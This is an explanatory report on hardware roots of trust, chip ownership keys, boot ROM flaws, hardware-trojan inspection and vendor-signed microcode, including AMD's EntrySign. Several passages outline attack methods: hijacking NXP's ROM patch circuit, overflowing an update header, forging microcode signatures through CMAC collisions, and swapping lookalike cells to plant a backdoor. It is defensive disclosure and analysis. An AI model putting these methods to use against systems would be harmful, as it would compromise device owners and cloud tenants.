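A company that locked 50,000 chips with one key and then lost that key could still run the chips and sign updates with its code key, but it couldn't release them for sale. If it later lost the code key too, it could never update them again. Good backups make both losses unlikely. An owner returning a chip can usually unlock it before shipping if it still has the locking key. The override is most useful to small buyers with poor key management and to anyone whose chips a stranger might lock in transit.

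However, the override can give the vendor full control despite dual signing. Once the chip is Uninitialised, the vendor can sign new firmware both as itself and with an owner key it has just generated. The owner loses its veto, which was the main benefit of installing a key. The vendor must first reach the machine or its management controller, so the risk is fairly small for a company with its own guarded building and a well-protected management network. It is much larger for machines in somebody else's data centre or at a repair shop.

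The recovery key could also leak. The reference design has room for only one recovery key's hash, which can't be replaced in the field, so every chip that accepts a stolen key will go on accepting it. MSI's customers had the same problem with Boot Guard. CHIPS Alliance suggests that chipmakers who want to be able to replace the key add more slots and a way to revoke old keys. This would take only a few extra fuses and seems well worth doing.

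The option to disable the override is a compromise. An owner would disable the override when installing the locking key, but Hillier and Zhang's outline of the lock command has no field for this, so a vendor offering the option would have to add one. Hillier and Zhang also warn that an owner who disables the override may have to pay for devices that nobody can unlock. Disabling it is probably the right choice for a large owner with several secure copies of its keys, and other owners can keep the override.

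Caliptra's reference design lets the chipmaker choose instead. If the fuses for the recovery key's hash are blank, the ROM treats the override as permanently disabled. A buyer that wants the override disabled has to order the chip that way, and should also ask whether the factory has locked that area of the fuses, since someone could otherwise burn in a hash later. The chip should then come with a tested backup procedure, because it would be unable to boot if the record were lost and there was no backup.

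An owner could get partial protection by burning its own key hash into Caliptra's separate owner fuses. The ROM uses that hash whenever the ownership record doesn't supply a code key, so after an override the chip would still require firmware signed by the original owner. But the hash is permanent, so a later buyer would need firmware signed by the original owner just to start the chip and install new keys, which defeats much of the purpose of a transferable design.

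A cloud company that commissions its own chips can have the hash of its own key burned into the recovery slot, because CHIPS Alliance uses the same hash format for the owner key and the recovery key. The company can then rescue a chip after losing the ordinary locking key, and the outside vendor has no override. However, if the company later sells those chips, it will hold the override over their new owners.

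## Boot ROM and the silicon beneath it

Caliptra's boot ROM contains the code that requires an owner's signature as well as the vendor's. Nobody can rewrite that code after manufacture, so the vendor cannot remove the rule from chips it has already sold. OpenTitan's ownership rules are in the ROM extension, which the vendor can update. A buyer worried that its vendor will change the terms later is therefore better off with the rules in ROM.

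But the owner cannot change the boot ROM either. If it has a flaw, anyone who discovers it can exploit it for as long as the chip is in use. A vendor that keeps the source code secret has a head start in finding flaws, and a deliberate weakness could look just like a mistake. If the vendor publishes the code, the buyer still has to find out whether the factory put that code into the chip.

### Signature algorithms fixed for the life of the chip

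The boot ROM can check only the signature algorithms its designers built in. Elliptic-curve signatures are short and quick to check, but a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. A chip whose ROM supported no other algorithm would then accept forged vendor firmware, and no update could add a better algorithm to the ROM.

OpenTitan's ROM therefore requires each ROM extension to have a valid signature made with ECDSA-P256, an elliptic-curve algorithm. Unless a fuse setting turns the second check off, it also requires one made with ML-DSA-87, a newer algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. With both checks on, a forger has to defeat both algorithms, so the pairing also helps if someone finds a weakness in ML-DSA-87, which has had far fewer years of scrutiny.

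A chip with the second check turned off will probably depend on elliptic curves permanently, so a buyer should ask whether the factory turned it on. The vendor has more freedom to change how the owner's firmware is checked, because the ROM extension verifies those signatures and an update could give it a new algorithm. But the ROM would still check that update with the two old algorithms. If both were broken, an attacker could replace the ROM extension, including the new check.

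The vendor's keys are almost as permanent. If one leaks, the vendor can mark it invalid in the OpenTitan chips it makes afterwards without redesigning the ROM, but this does not protect chips it made earlier. The ROM also sorts keys by type, and a production chip rejects a ROM extension signed with a test key. That makes a repeat of PKfail, in which manufacturers shipped machines that trusted test keys, much less likely.

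### Patching a ROM that cannot change

Vendors manufacture the boot ROM as part of the chip's circuits, so they have to finish it early, and they often find mistakes later. Some chips therefore include a circuit that intercepts reads from chosen ROM addresses and supplies different instructions. The designer can store these corrections in fuses or in flash. Whoever can add corrections can change what the processor runs, even though the ROM itself cannot change.

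Oxide Computer, which designs servers, found such a circuit, undocumented by NXP, in the LPC55S69, a small NXP processor it was evaluating as a root of trust. *Exploiting Undocumented Hardware Blocks in the LPC55S69* (Abbott, 2021) describes how Oxide's engineers translated the ROM back into readable code to see how secure boot worked. They found that the ROM loads a table of patches from a protected area of flash at each boot. Several of the patches concerned power settings, which NXP may not have finalized until late in the chip's development.

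The patches were reasonable, but NXP had left the circuit open to every program on the chip, even those with the fewest privileges. A malicious program could use it as follows:

1. The program chooses a ROM function that more privileged software is likely to call, such as the one that writes to flash.
2. It uses the patch circuit to replace the function's first instruction with a jump to its own code.
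3. The next time privileged software calls the function, the malicious code runs with that software's privileges.

Abbott also patched the ROM function that checks whether firmware is genuine, so that it approved any firmware. Arm, which designed the processor core, had seen this danger in its own similar patching unit and prohibited chipmakers from including that unit in chips with this kind of isolation between programs.

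Secure boot survived because a reset clears any patches a program has made. Oxide's engineers found no way to lock the circuit on existing chips, though software can block access to it with the chip's memory protection unit. A developer who had read only the official documentation would have had no reason to do so. MITRE's *CVE-2021-31532* (2021), the official record of the flaw, lists the same circuit in several related NXP chips.

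This flaw was useful to someone already running a program on the chip, but the patch table matters more for the control a vendor keeps. A vendor that could rewrite the table after delivery could change the first code the chip runs without altering the ROM. According to NXP's documentation, nobody can reprogram its part of the protected flash. A buyer of any root of trust should ask whether the ROM has a patch mechanism, where it stores the patches and who can add one.

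### A ROM flaw that only new chips could fix

Oxide kept the LPC55S69 as its root of trust and found a second flaw in December 2021, in the ROM code that installs firmware updates. Abbott (2022) explains in *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* that each update begins with a header of eight 16-byte blocks. The ROM copies the header into memory before it checks the signature, and it takes the number of blocks to copy from the header itself. If an attacker puts in a much larger number, the ROM copies past the end of the reserved space and overwrites other data. An update with the right contents can use this to make the chip run the attacker's code.

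The attacker needed no valid signature, only a way to send the chip an update, either over one of several simple wired connections or through software on the chip that passed updates to the ROM. The malicious code would not survive a reset, and a properly configured chip would detect any changes to its firmware at the next boot. But the ROM handles updates from the wired connections while the unique device secret is still readable, so an attacker using one could copy the secret and impersonate the chip even after a reset.

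NXP confirmed that the correction required a new ROM, and therefore new chips. NXP's *MCU ROM SB2 loader Vulnerability* (November 2022) says corrected LPC55 chips have a date code of 2222 or later, which by the usual convention means the 22nd week of 2022. For some batches of another product, the date code wasn't enough, and customers had to read the ROM version from each chip. The bulletin listed no corrected chips for three product families.

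Owners of older chips could switch off the vulnerable update and recovery modes, but they would lose a convenient way to repair a chip with damaged firmware. NXP also suggested that software that passes updates to the ROM should first check the header with a ROM function. Abbott had patched this same function to approve everything, so a malicious program could have defeated the check on a chip with the earlier flaw.

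After the first discovery, NXP told Oxide that it showed its ROM code only to approved security test laboratories. Abbott was surprised to find another flaw in code that NXP said had been through such reviews, and argued that customers should be able to read the code. Two flaws in one chip are a small sample, but they show that a buyer can't rely on confidential review by approved laboratories alone.

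### A brief gap in Intel's management engine

Intel's management engine is a small computer inside the chipset. It loads firmware for other parts of the chipset, and Boot Guard depends on it. Some of those parts can read and write the engine's memory directly unless a filter blocks them. Intel (2020) explains in a white paper on the flaw CVE-2019-0090 that the filter was off whenever the engine came out of a reset, and that the boot ROM turned it on several hundred microseconds later. In that gap, a component an attacker controlled could read the engine's memory or change it to take over the running ROM code.

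An attacker first had to control one of those components, such as the sensor hub, when the engine restarted. Researchers at the security firm Positive Technologies did this on a board whose maker had not completed the last manufacturing step, which locks the security settings. They installed their own sensor hub firmware, then restarted the engine or waited for it to wake from a low-power state.

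A successful attacker could obtain the machine's attestation keys and the chipset key, from which the engine derives its other keys. They could also load their own engine firmware and bypass Boot Guard. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* adds that an attacker could pass off another computer as the victim's, and that nobody could detect the theft of the chipset key. Most Intel chipsets from the previous five years had the flaw.

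Positive Technologies said that no firmware update could fix the vulnerability. In April 2020, Intel's *Determine security ramifications to protect personal data and information* said that updates should mitigate local attacks and that Intel knew of no real-world exploits. Both statements can be true, because the ROM in the affected chipsets has no patching mechanism, but new firmware can block the known ways to reach the flaw. On one generation, for example, before the engine sleeps or restarts, its firmware blocks other components from accessing its memory, then restores access once the filter is on. Intel's later chipsets start with the filter on.

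The workaround is weaker against someone who can open the machine and reinstall older firmware. Only some of the affected chipsets have hardware protection against this, and Intel's list shows that the chipset in its Purley server platform lacks it. Replacing stolen keys is also difficult. Intel can normally send new attestation keys to machines with corrected firmware, but it acknowledges that this is no longer secure once an attacker has compromised the ROM, which generates the key that protects the delivery.

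### Matching a chip to its published source

OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their ROM code, so anyone can look for flaws like these. But a buyer also needs evidence that the chip contains the published code. A reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, can provide part of that evidence. The buyer can compile the ROM and compare its hash with that of the file the vendor sent to the factory.

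It is harder to confirm that the factory put this file in the chip. Engineers can sometimes read a ROM through a debug port, as Oxide did with NXP's, but the chip's own circuits handle that read, so a chip could be built to return the published code while running something else.

OpenTitan mixes information about the ROM into the key behind the chip's identity. If the ROM later changed, the chip would no longer match its factory certificate. But a chip that had the wrong ROM from the start would match, because the factory would have certified it with that ROM.

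CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's circuit description too, but the specification does not cover how a chipmaker prepares the circuits for a particular factory, what physical countermeasures it adds, or how it tests and initialises the finished chips. It also leaves out attackers who open the chip's package. These omissions are sensible for a design that many companies will manufacture in different ways, but a buyer has to rely on the vendor for assurance about these steps.

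### What auditors found in Caliptra's source

Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine Caliptra's ROM and firmware in August and September 2023. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on testing, according to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023). Their most relevant finding was a high-risk flaw in the ROM code that verifies firmware. Another part of the same chip could interfere with the circuit that computes hashes, making the ROM verify a clean copy of the firmware but load and run a malicious one.

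A vendor would have been well placed to exploit this flaw, because it designs the rest of the chip. The Caliptra team fixed it and everything else in the report by 13 October, before the specification's first release in March 2024. A flaw in similar NXP code was discovered only after the chips were on sale, and fixing it required new silicon. This difference is the best argument for an early public audit of a boot ROM.

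Caliptra's firmware is in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but hundreds of blocks of the code bypass some of Rust's checks. Kisliakov and colleagues reported that they didn't have time to examine them all and gave priority to those an attacker could reach from outside. They also found gaps in the defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip, for instance through its power supply, so that it skips an instruction. Google engineers proposed protecting more functions after seeing the first draft, and the October retest revealed one more issue.

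Caliptra at that time also depended on another component to load its firmware and had no way to measure that component's firmware, so a buyer would have had to trust the component as well as Caliptra. The circuit description was outside the audit's formal scope, although the consultants referred to it and looked briefly at the elliptic-curve part. Their review is good evidence about one version of the source code, but it can't show whether a chipmaker later used a different version or connected the design to something harmful.

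### Comparing finished chips with their layouts

To check the circuits themselves, someone has to look at the silicon. Chip designers build circuits from standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple logical operation, and fill the gaps between them with cells that do nothing. A saboteur at the factory could put a working cell where the design has filler, or swap one working cell for another.

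Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether an electron microscope could reveal such changes. They used four chips that Moos, a team member, had designed and had manufactured, with process sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Process size is a rough label for how small a chip's features are, and recent AI accelerators use much finer processes. The team could not alter finished chips, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, so Moos altered the design files. He made ten changes for each chip, and his colleagues had to find them without knowing where they were.

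The searchers ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer in thousands of overlapping images and aligned these with the design. Software then compared each cell with a reference image of its type. It found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells and raised about 500 false alarms, many due to dust and debris. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

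In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) later searched the same images for the replaced cells using a different method, which compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots.

| Process size | Cells on the chip | Imaging time | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
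|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer method produced many false alarms at 65 nanometres because it misidentified bright blemishes in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

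These chips were small. Photographing just under one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take one microscope more than three years, while Caliptra's quarter of a square millimetre would take about nine hours. A buyer could therefore consider checking only the root of trust, although finer processes would need more detailed images and the rest of the chip could still contain something harmful.

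Both studies assume that any sabotage happens after the original layout is made, at the factory or in transit. This is a serious limitation for a buyer that distrusts the vendor, because the vendor produces the layout. A perfect match would show that the factory followed that layout. To connect the chip to the published source, the buyer would also need to get the layout from the vendor and check that it implements the published circuits and nothing else.

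### Cells that look alike but do opposite things

The three misses at 28 nanometres could have been due to poor images, in which case a better microscope would solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues investigated this by combining 50 images of each type of cell, which removed most of the noise. They then scored how alike any two cells of the same width but different function were:

similarity = matching vias / all distinct vias in the two cells

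If two cells have 16 distinct vias in total and 12 match, the score is 0.75. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three larger processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs of cells at 28 nanometres had a score of exactly 1, as did one pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. The images of these pairs showed the same vias in the same places, so sharper images of the same kind would not have helped distinguish them by their vias.

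Most of the lookalikes have opposite functions. For example, an inverter flips a bit, while a buffer passes it through unchanged. At 28 nanometres, some inverters and buffers were indistinguishable by this measure, and a saboteur could swap one for the other without moving any wires.

To find out what such a swap could achieve, Dorschel and colleagues laid out a complete chip design around Ibex, the processor core that OpenTitan uses. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the privilege check always pass. Any program could then read protected secrets or interfere with secure boot. They did not manufacture the altered chips, and ordinary testing might well catch this change, since it would show as soon as a program tried something forbidden. A change that stayed dormant until it received a secret trigger would be harder to catch but would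 need many more altered cells.

If the designer avoids the nine types of cell in those five pairs, a saboteur has no lookalike to swap in. For the 28-nanometre design, this added only 0.013% to the area and 0.022% to the power consumption. The designer has to make this change before manufacture, so a buyer large enough to commission its own chips could require it in the contract, but other buyers would have to hope that the vendor had made it.

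### From a few samples to every chip

Electron microscope inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can never use the chips it has checked. One sample may be enough if a saboteur altered the templates from which the factory prints every chip. It is much less useful if someone slips a few altered chips into one customer's order. If a share f of the chips in a large delivery are altered, the chance that m randomly chosen samples include at least one of them is:

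1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose 100 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are altered, so f is 0.01. If the buyer destroys ten chips to inspect them, it has about a 10% chance of picking at least one altered chip. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to destroy about 300, and its inspectors would still have to notice the alteration.

Huang (2023) proposed a gentler method called Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS). Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light of about 1,050 nanometres, so a lightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back. The chip is undamaged and can stay on its circuit board, so a buyer could in principle check every chip it receives. But the wavelength is far too long to show individual transistors on a modern chip, so the method reveals only large and medium-sized features, such as an extra block of circuitry.

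Huang therefore combines infrared imaging with self-tests, in which the chip runs set inputs through its own circuits and checks the results. The infrared image is meant to rule out extra circuitry that could fake a pass by detecting the test and supplying the right answers. In *IRIS*, a talk from December 2024, Huang claimed only that the method works on one common type of chip and provides supporting evidence of correct construction.

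The combination is weakest against changes that add no circuitry. A factory can alter the dopants, the trace elements that determine how each transistor conducts, without changing the shapes or wiring. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) deals with sabotage that also passes self-tests. A self-test typically condenses many results into one short value, and an altered circuit can occasionally produce the same value as a correct one. Advanced microscopes can in theory detect altered dopants, but the paper described this as extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues also expected that dopant-sensitive images of uniformly high quality across a whole chip would be costly to get.

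Measuring a chip's power consumption or other side effects doesn't fill this gap either. According to the 2015 paper, the smallest change such measurements can typically detect is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the original design. That is 150 to 1,500 cells on a chip with 1.5 million, whereas the backdoor in the Ibex core needed only two.

Vendors could make inspection easier, but makers of security chips do nothing to help users inspect them, according to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog, bunniestudios. Huang's own password-storage device, Precursor, avoids a dedicated security chip by using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after delivery. A saboteur at the factory would have trouble targeting a circuit that nobody had loaded yet. However, FPGAs are expensive, and Huang developed IRIS partly in the hope of replacing them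 with a cheaper chip that users could still check.

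## Microcode and firmware that only the vendor can sign

Intel and AMD can change how their processors behave after delivery, so even a perfect inspection of a chip's circuits can't establish what the chip will do. They make these changes through microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that the vendor can patch with signed updates, and through firmware for small management processors that run beside the main cores. A buyer who owns the board firmware and everything that starts after it may still be unable to write any of this code.

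### How a processor loads a microcode patch

The processor's circuits carry out simple instructions directly and break complex ones into smaller operations, which the vendor stores in a microcode ROM. Nobody can rewrite this ROM, so the vendor adds a small writable memory for corrections and a set of match registers, each holding an address in the ROM. When the processor reaches one of these addresses, it continues with the patch in the writable memory (Kollenda, Koppe et al., 2018, *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*). The circuit that Oxide found in NXP's boot ROM works much the same way.

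Intel or AMD writes and signs each microcode patch, but the board maker or the operating system's publisher usually supplies the file. According to Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*, an Intel processor first looks for a patch in the board's flash and loads any it finds before running the board firmware's first instruction. The board firmware can load a patch later, and so can the operating system, as it starts or while it is running.

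Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023), in *CustomProcessingUnit*, worked out how Intel's Goldmont chips, a low-power family, check a patch:

1. The processor copies the patch into a protected area, probably part of its own cache, so that other software can't change the patch during the check.
2. It checks that the patch is for this model and that its security version is no lower than that of the patch already loaded.
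3. It hashes the public key in the file and compares the result with a hash of Intel's key in the microcode.
4. It combines a random number from the file with a secret in the chip to produce a decryption key, and decrypts the patch.
5. It verifies Intel's signature on the decrypted patch.
6. It follows the commands in the patch, which write the new microcode and set the match registers.

The hash in step 3 serves the same purpose as the key hash in a board's fuses, but Intel chose it, and neither the owner nor the board maker can replace it. The encryption also prevents the owner from reading the patch.

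The writable memory generally loses its contents when the processor resets, so the machine has to reload the patch at every boot. This gives the owner some protection, because a bad patch is rarely permanent. It would also help a vendor hide a malicious patch, which could go to a single customer and disappear at the next restart, whereas altered silicon remains available for inspection for years.

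A microcode patch can change how a processor's instructions behave. Kollenda and colleagues wrote patches for old AMD chips that made the processor's timer less precise and turned an unused instruction into a memory check. They note that microcode can read data reserved for the operating system's core, and that the operating system can't observe this. Borrello and colleagues patched the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it returned the text "Hello World!". Programs use such numbers to create encryption keys, so a subtler version of this patch could make a machine's keys predictable.

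A microcode patch can't add circuits, and it runs only when some event triggers it. It can hold at most 96 operations on the old AMD chips and 384 on Goldmont. But the malicious patches described in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) worked on those AMD chips, so even 96 operations are enough for a backdoor.

### Firmware for the management processors

AMD's equivalent of Intel's management engine is the AMD Secure Processor, a small core on the same chip as the main ones. Intel's engine and AMD's each have a boot ROM that loads firmware from the board's flash and checks the vendor's signature on it. The board maker normally packages this firmware with its own, so an owner who installs an update from Dell or Lenovo often installs new code from Intel or AMD too. Flash keeps its contents without power, so the firmware, unlike a microcode patch, is still there after a restart.

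| Code | Where it runs | Where the machine gets it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode patch | The main cores | The board's flash or the operating system's disk | How instructions behave |
| Intel management engine firmware | The chipset | The board's flash | Boot Guard, other chipset firmware and, on some models, remote management |
| AMD Secure Processor firmware | A separate core in the processor | The board's flash, and for some parts the operating system's disk | The start of the main cores, the keys of encrypted virtual machines and their attestation |

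These processors have had serious flaws of their own. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (August 2026) reported problems in AMD's code for the Trusted Platform Module in PCs. Only AMD could write the fixes, which had been available since May.

### Why the owner's key does not reach this code

UEFI Secure Boot runs on the main cores. By the time it checks its first signature, the management processor has started and the main cores may have loaded a microcode patch. Neither step uses the owner's keys. The check also consists of ordinary instructions, and a malicious patch could in principle change how one of them behaves so that a comparison always succeeds. The reliability of the owner's signature check therefore depends on the vendor's microcode.

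An owner's key can still control how patches get onto the machine. A buyer that signs its own board firmware chooses which Intel-signed patch to include in it, and a buyer that signs its own operating system chooses which one the system loads later. This control is weaker than the owner's veto under Caliptra's dual signing, because the processor will accept an Intel-signed patch from anyone with full control of the operating system, whether or not the owner approved it.

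### Signing a patch and delivering it

A vendor that has signed a patch still needs someone to install it on the owner's machine, and whoever does so rarely checks what is in it. Red Hat, which publishes a version of Linux, says in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has little or no visibility into such files and mostly acts as a "release vehicle" for them. The vendor can in practice change a machine's microcode remotely if the machine installs updates automatically, but not if the owner keeps it offline or approves each update by hand.

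A vendor would find it harder to deliver a malicious patch to only one customer than to sign it. On Goldmont, the signed information includes the processor model but no serial number, so anyone who obtained a copy of the patch could use it against any machine of that model, including those of the vendor's other customers. Intel publishes its patches for Linux, and Borrello and colleagues mention a public collection of 453 Intel patches, so an owner can compare a patch's hash with that of the public copy. A match shows that the owner received the same file as everyone else, but not that the file is harmless.

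A vendor can also use an ordinary public release to make product changes that owners dislike. An AMD firmware update in 2026 removed an encryption feature from Ryzen processors, according to *New AMD Update Leaves Countless Users Vulnerable To Attacks* (Fadilpasic, 2026). Owners who want the fixes in a release generally can't decline the rest of it. For example, each Intel microcode patch usually contains everything in the earlier ones.

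### EntrySign

In September 2024, a Google team told AMD it had found a way to make Zen processors, AMD's main line since 2017, accept microcode that AMD had not signed. The flaw, called EntrySign, was in how the processor hashed a patch before checking its signature.

Signing a file's hash is safe only if nobody can find a second file with the same hash. AMD used a function called CMAC to compute the hash. CMAC is a message authentication code, meant for two parties who share a secret key K and want to detect changes made by outsiders without the key. It was never meant to withstand someone who knows K. CMAC divides the message into 16-byte blocks M₁, M₂ and so on, and encrypts each one together with the previous result:

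Cᵢ = E_K(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

Here E_K is encryption with the key and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The last result is the code for the whole message. (CMAC treats the final block slightly differently, which doesn't affect the argument.) Suppose a forger who knows K rewrites the early blocks of a patch, so that the running result changes from Cⱼ₋₁ to C′ⱼ₋₁. The forger can cancel the difference by choosing the next block as follows:

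M′ⱼ = Mⱼ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁ ⊕ C′ⱼ₋₁

From this block on, every result matches the original patch's, and so does the final code. AMD's signature on the original patch is therefore also valid for the forged one. A secure hash function has no key and doesn't allow this shortcut.

Every processor needs the key K to check patches, so a key taken from one chip works on every chip that shares it. Google's March 2025 write-up, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), reports that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was the example key in NIST's publication on CMAC. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. A secret key would only have delayed the attack, since Google's team expected someone to extract it eventually, for instance with an electron microscope.

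AMD had also used CMAC to check its public key, so the team could make new public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's and sign patches with the matching private keys.

Google's first advisory covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin in April 2025. Google released a demonstration patch that made the random-number instruction always return 4. The patch also set the flag that marks a number as invalid, so correctly written programs would ignore the 4.

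### What EntrySign meant for confidential virtual machines

To use EntrySign, an attacker needed full administrator control of the host machine; administrator control of a rented virtual machine wasn't enough. On an ordinary server, an intruder with control of the host can already read almost everything, but Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) warns that a malicious patch could also compromise system management mode, a part of the board firmware that is normally hidden from the operating system.

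The flaw was much more serious for AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts a tenant's memory so that the cloud company can't read or alter it. But the company's administrators have the control that EntrySign required, so they could use a forged patch to break the secrecy and integrity of the tenant's machine, even under SEV-SNP, the newest version of the feature.

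AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. An update to the Secure Processor ensures the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load a forged patch. AMD used one vendor-signed layer to repair another, so no owner could have written either part of the fix.

The fix was slow to reach machines. AMD gave it to board makers in December 2024, and one of them, ASUS, accidentally revealed the flaw in its release notes a month later. Google and AMD published details of it in February 2025, 131 days after Google reported it. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the complete fix still requires new board firmware from the manufacturer, not just an operating system update.

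A tenant can check for the fix without relying on the cloud company's word, because an SEV-SNP machine's attestation report includes its firmware and microcode versions. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of anyone using the attack. That is only weak reassurance, since a forged patch would normally have disappeared at the next restart.

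EntrySign is the best public evidence of how much power the ability to sign microcode gives. Google's engineers could redefine instructions on processors they had only bought, and AMD has always been able to do the same. EntrySign also shows that others can gain this power without AMD losing its private key, so even a buyer that trusts AMD completely has to consider who else might be able to sign.

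Hobbyists and researchers have since used the flaw to write their own microcode. *The Angry Path to Zen* (Kollenda, 2025) presents a set of tools for this that work on unpatched machines. Owners of those machines can now change their microcode, but so can any intruder with sufficient access, as with MSI's leaked Boot Guard keys.

### How far outsiders can read the code

Researchers from Positive Technologies used a flaw in Intel's management engine to switch Goldmont chips into Red Unlock, a debug mode that Intel's engineers use. They copied the microcode out of the chip and found the key that decrypts patches. According to Packet Storm's *Researchers Extract Secret Key Used To Encrypt Intel CPU Code*, Intel replied that the private signing key is not in the chip. Outsiders could therefore read Goldmont patches but not sign new ones.

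Borrello and colleagues used this access for the first public, independent security analysis of an Intel update routine. They found the signature check sound, and couldn't turn the one minor weakness they found, the routine's use of the cache during decryption, into a working attack. This is reassuring about Goldmont, but it is weaker evidence about Intel's server processors, which have different secrets. Other researchers have unlocked the management engine on two mainstream Intel generations, but not the main cores.

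Outsiders have also made progress in reading AMD's microcode. Kollenda's team photographed the microcode ROM of a Zen 1 chip with an electron microscope and began to translate it. In November 2026, researchers described *SKYFALL*, an attack in which privileged software recovers decrypted patches from inside a running AMD processor. Outsiders can read some of this code, but usually only by exploiting a flaw that the vendor will then try to close.

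Experts can easily be wrong about code they can't access. Kollenda and colleagues wrote in 2018 that newer processors had effective signature checks, but by then Zen chips with the CMAC flaw had been on sale for over a year.

Kollenda and colleagues proposed a way to detect a malicious patch without reading it. The owner measures how long each instruction takes with no patch loaded, then loads the patch and measures again. A redirected instruction always takes longer. In one of their tests, an instruction that normally took 2 cycles took 8, and even the smallest possible insertion caused a measurable delay. However, honest patches redirect instructions too, so the owner learns which instructions have changed but not why. Kollenda and colleagues had also shown that a malicious patch can falsify the processor's own timer, so a careful owner would use an outside clock.

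### Refusing updates and keeping old ones

An owner can refuse a patch by not installing it, but an owner that refuses every patch will quickly accumulate known flaws, which attackers can read about in the vendors' advisories. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws at once in November 2026, though not all of them were in microcode or management firmware, and some had no fix yet.

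Refusing one update can also rule out later ones. AMD processors whose board firmware lacks the EntrySign fix can't accept patches in the new format. Updated Linux systems give these machines the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, so they miss any later microcode fixes.

Old versions may also fail attestation. A May bulletin from AMD (2026) lists the values that a patched machine should show in an SEV-SNP report, and a tenant's verifier can reject a machine with lower values. A cloud company that refuses updates could therefore lose its most careful customers. But a government or laboratory that runs its own verifier can accept any version.

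Pinning, which means staying on a chosen version, works best if the owner archives both the microcode and the matching board firmware. An archive protects the owner if the vendor withdraws a file or stops supplying it, perhaps because of export controls. It doesn't guarantee that the processor will accept the file later. Intel's *Runtime Microcode Update* (2023), which describes a design for future processors, shows how the vendor can limit the owner's choice. Each patch has a security version and may also specify a minimum. Suppose a processor is at security version 3 and the owner loads a patch with version 7 and a minimum of 5:

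- By default, the processor then rejects anything below 7.
- If the owner has chosen to confirm updates manually, it can still go back to version 5 or 6 until it confirms version 7.
- In either case, the running processor rejects the owner's archived version 3.

Intel sets the minimum when it signs the patch. It supports going back only to specific older patches, and each new patch can list up to 16 of them. Like the version counters in secure boot, this restriction also protects the owner against attackers. The Goldmont research depended on a management engine flaw that Intel had already fixed, and Techzine pointed out that anyone could reopen it by reinstalling the older firmware.

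A Linux feature could make pinning more practical. Since the EntrySign vulnerability, Linux loads a microcode patch on the affected AMD processors only if the file's hash is on a list in its own code. The developers wanted to block forged patches, but an owner that builds and signs its own version of Linux could presumably shorten the list to the patches it has approved. The check wouldn't cover patches that the board firmware loads earlier, or stop an intruder who had already taken over the operating system.

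A stronger version would put the owner's key into the processor. Kollenda and colleagues built one for old AMD chips, which accept unsigned patches. The first patch loaded at boot made the processor reject any later patch without a check code computed from the owner's key. Loading a patch then took about 13 times as long, but still a tiny fraction of a second. Limited space forced them to use a simpler cipher than they wanted. Trusted firmware also had to reinstall the protection at every boot. On a current processor, only the vendor could add such a feature. Kollenda and colleagues suggested that vendors offer a development mode for patches that owners sign themselves, but the vendor would still have to sign any patch used outside that mode.

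### Disabling management firmware and disclosing source code

Some owners can switch off much of Intel's management engine. In 2017, Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that stops the engine after it has helped start the machine. Intel said it had added the setting for equipment makers whose customers were evaluating a US government security programme, and that it didn't officially support the setting. The engine still has to run its ROM and some Intel-signed firmware first, so the setting reduces how much vendor code runs in normal use but doesn't remove that code from the boot process. It can also break features that depend on the engine, including remote management, so a buyer should test it on the exact server model.

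AMD's Secure Processor is harder to do without, because it starts the main cores. Menu options for disabling it usually only hide it from the operating system. A buyer who wants confidential virtual machines also needs it to manage those machines' keys.

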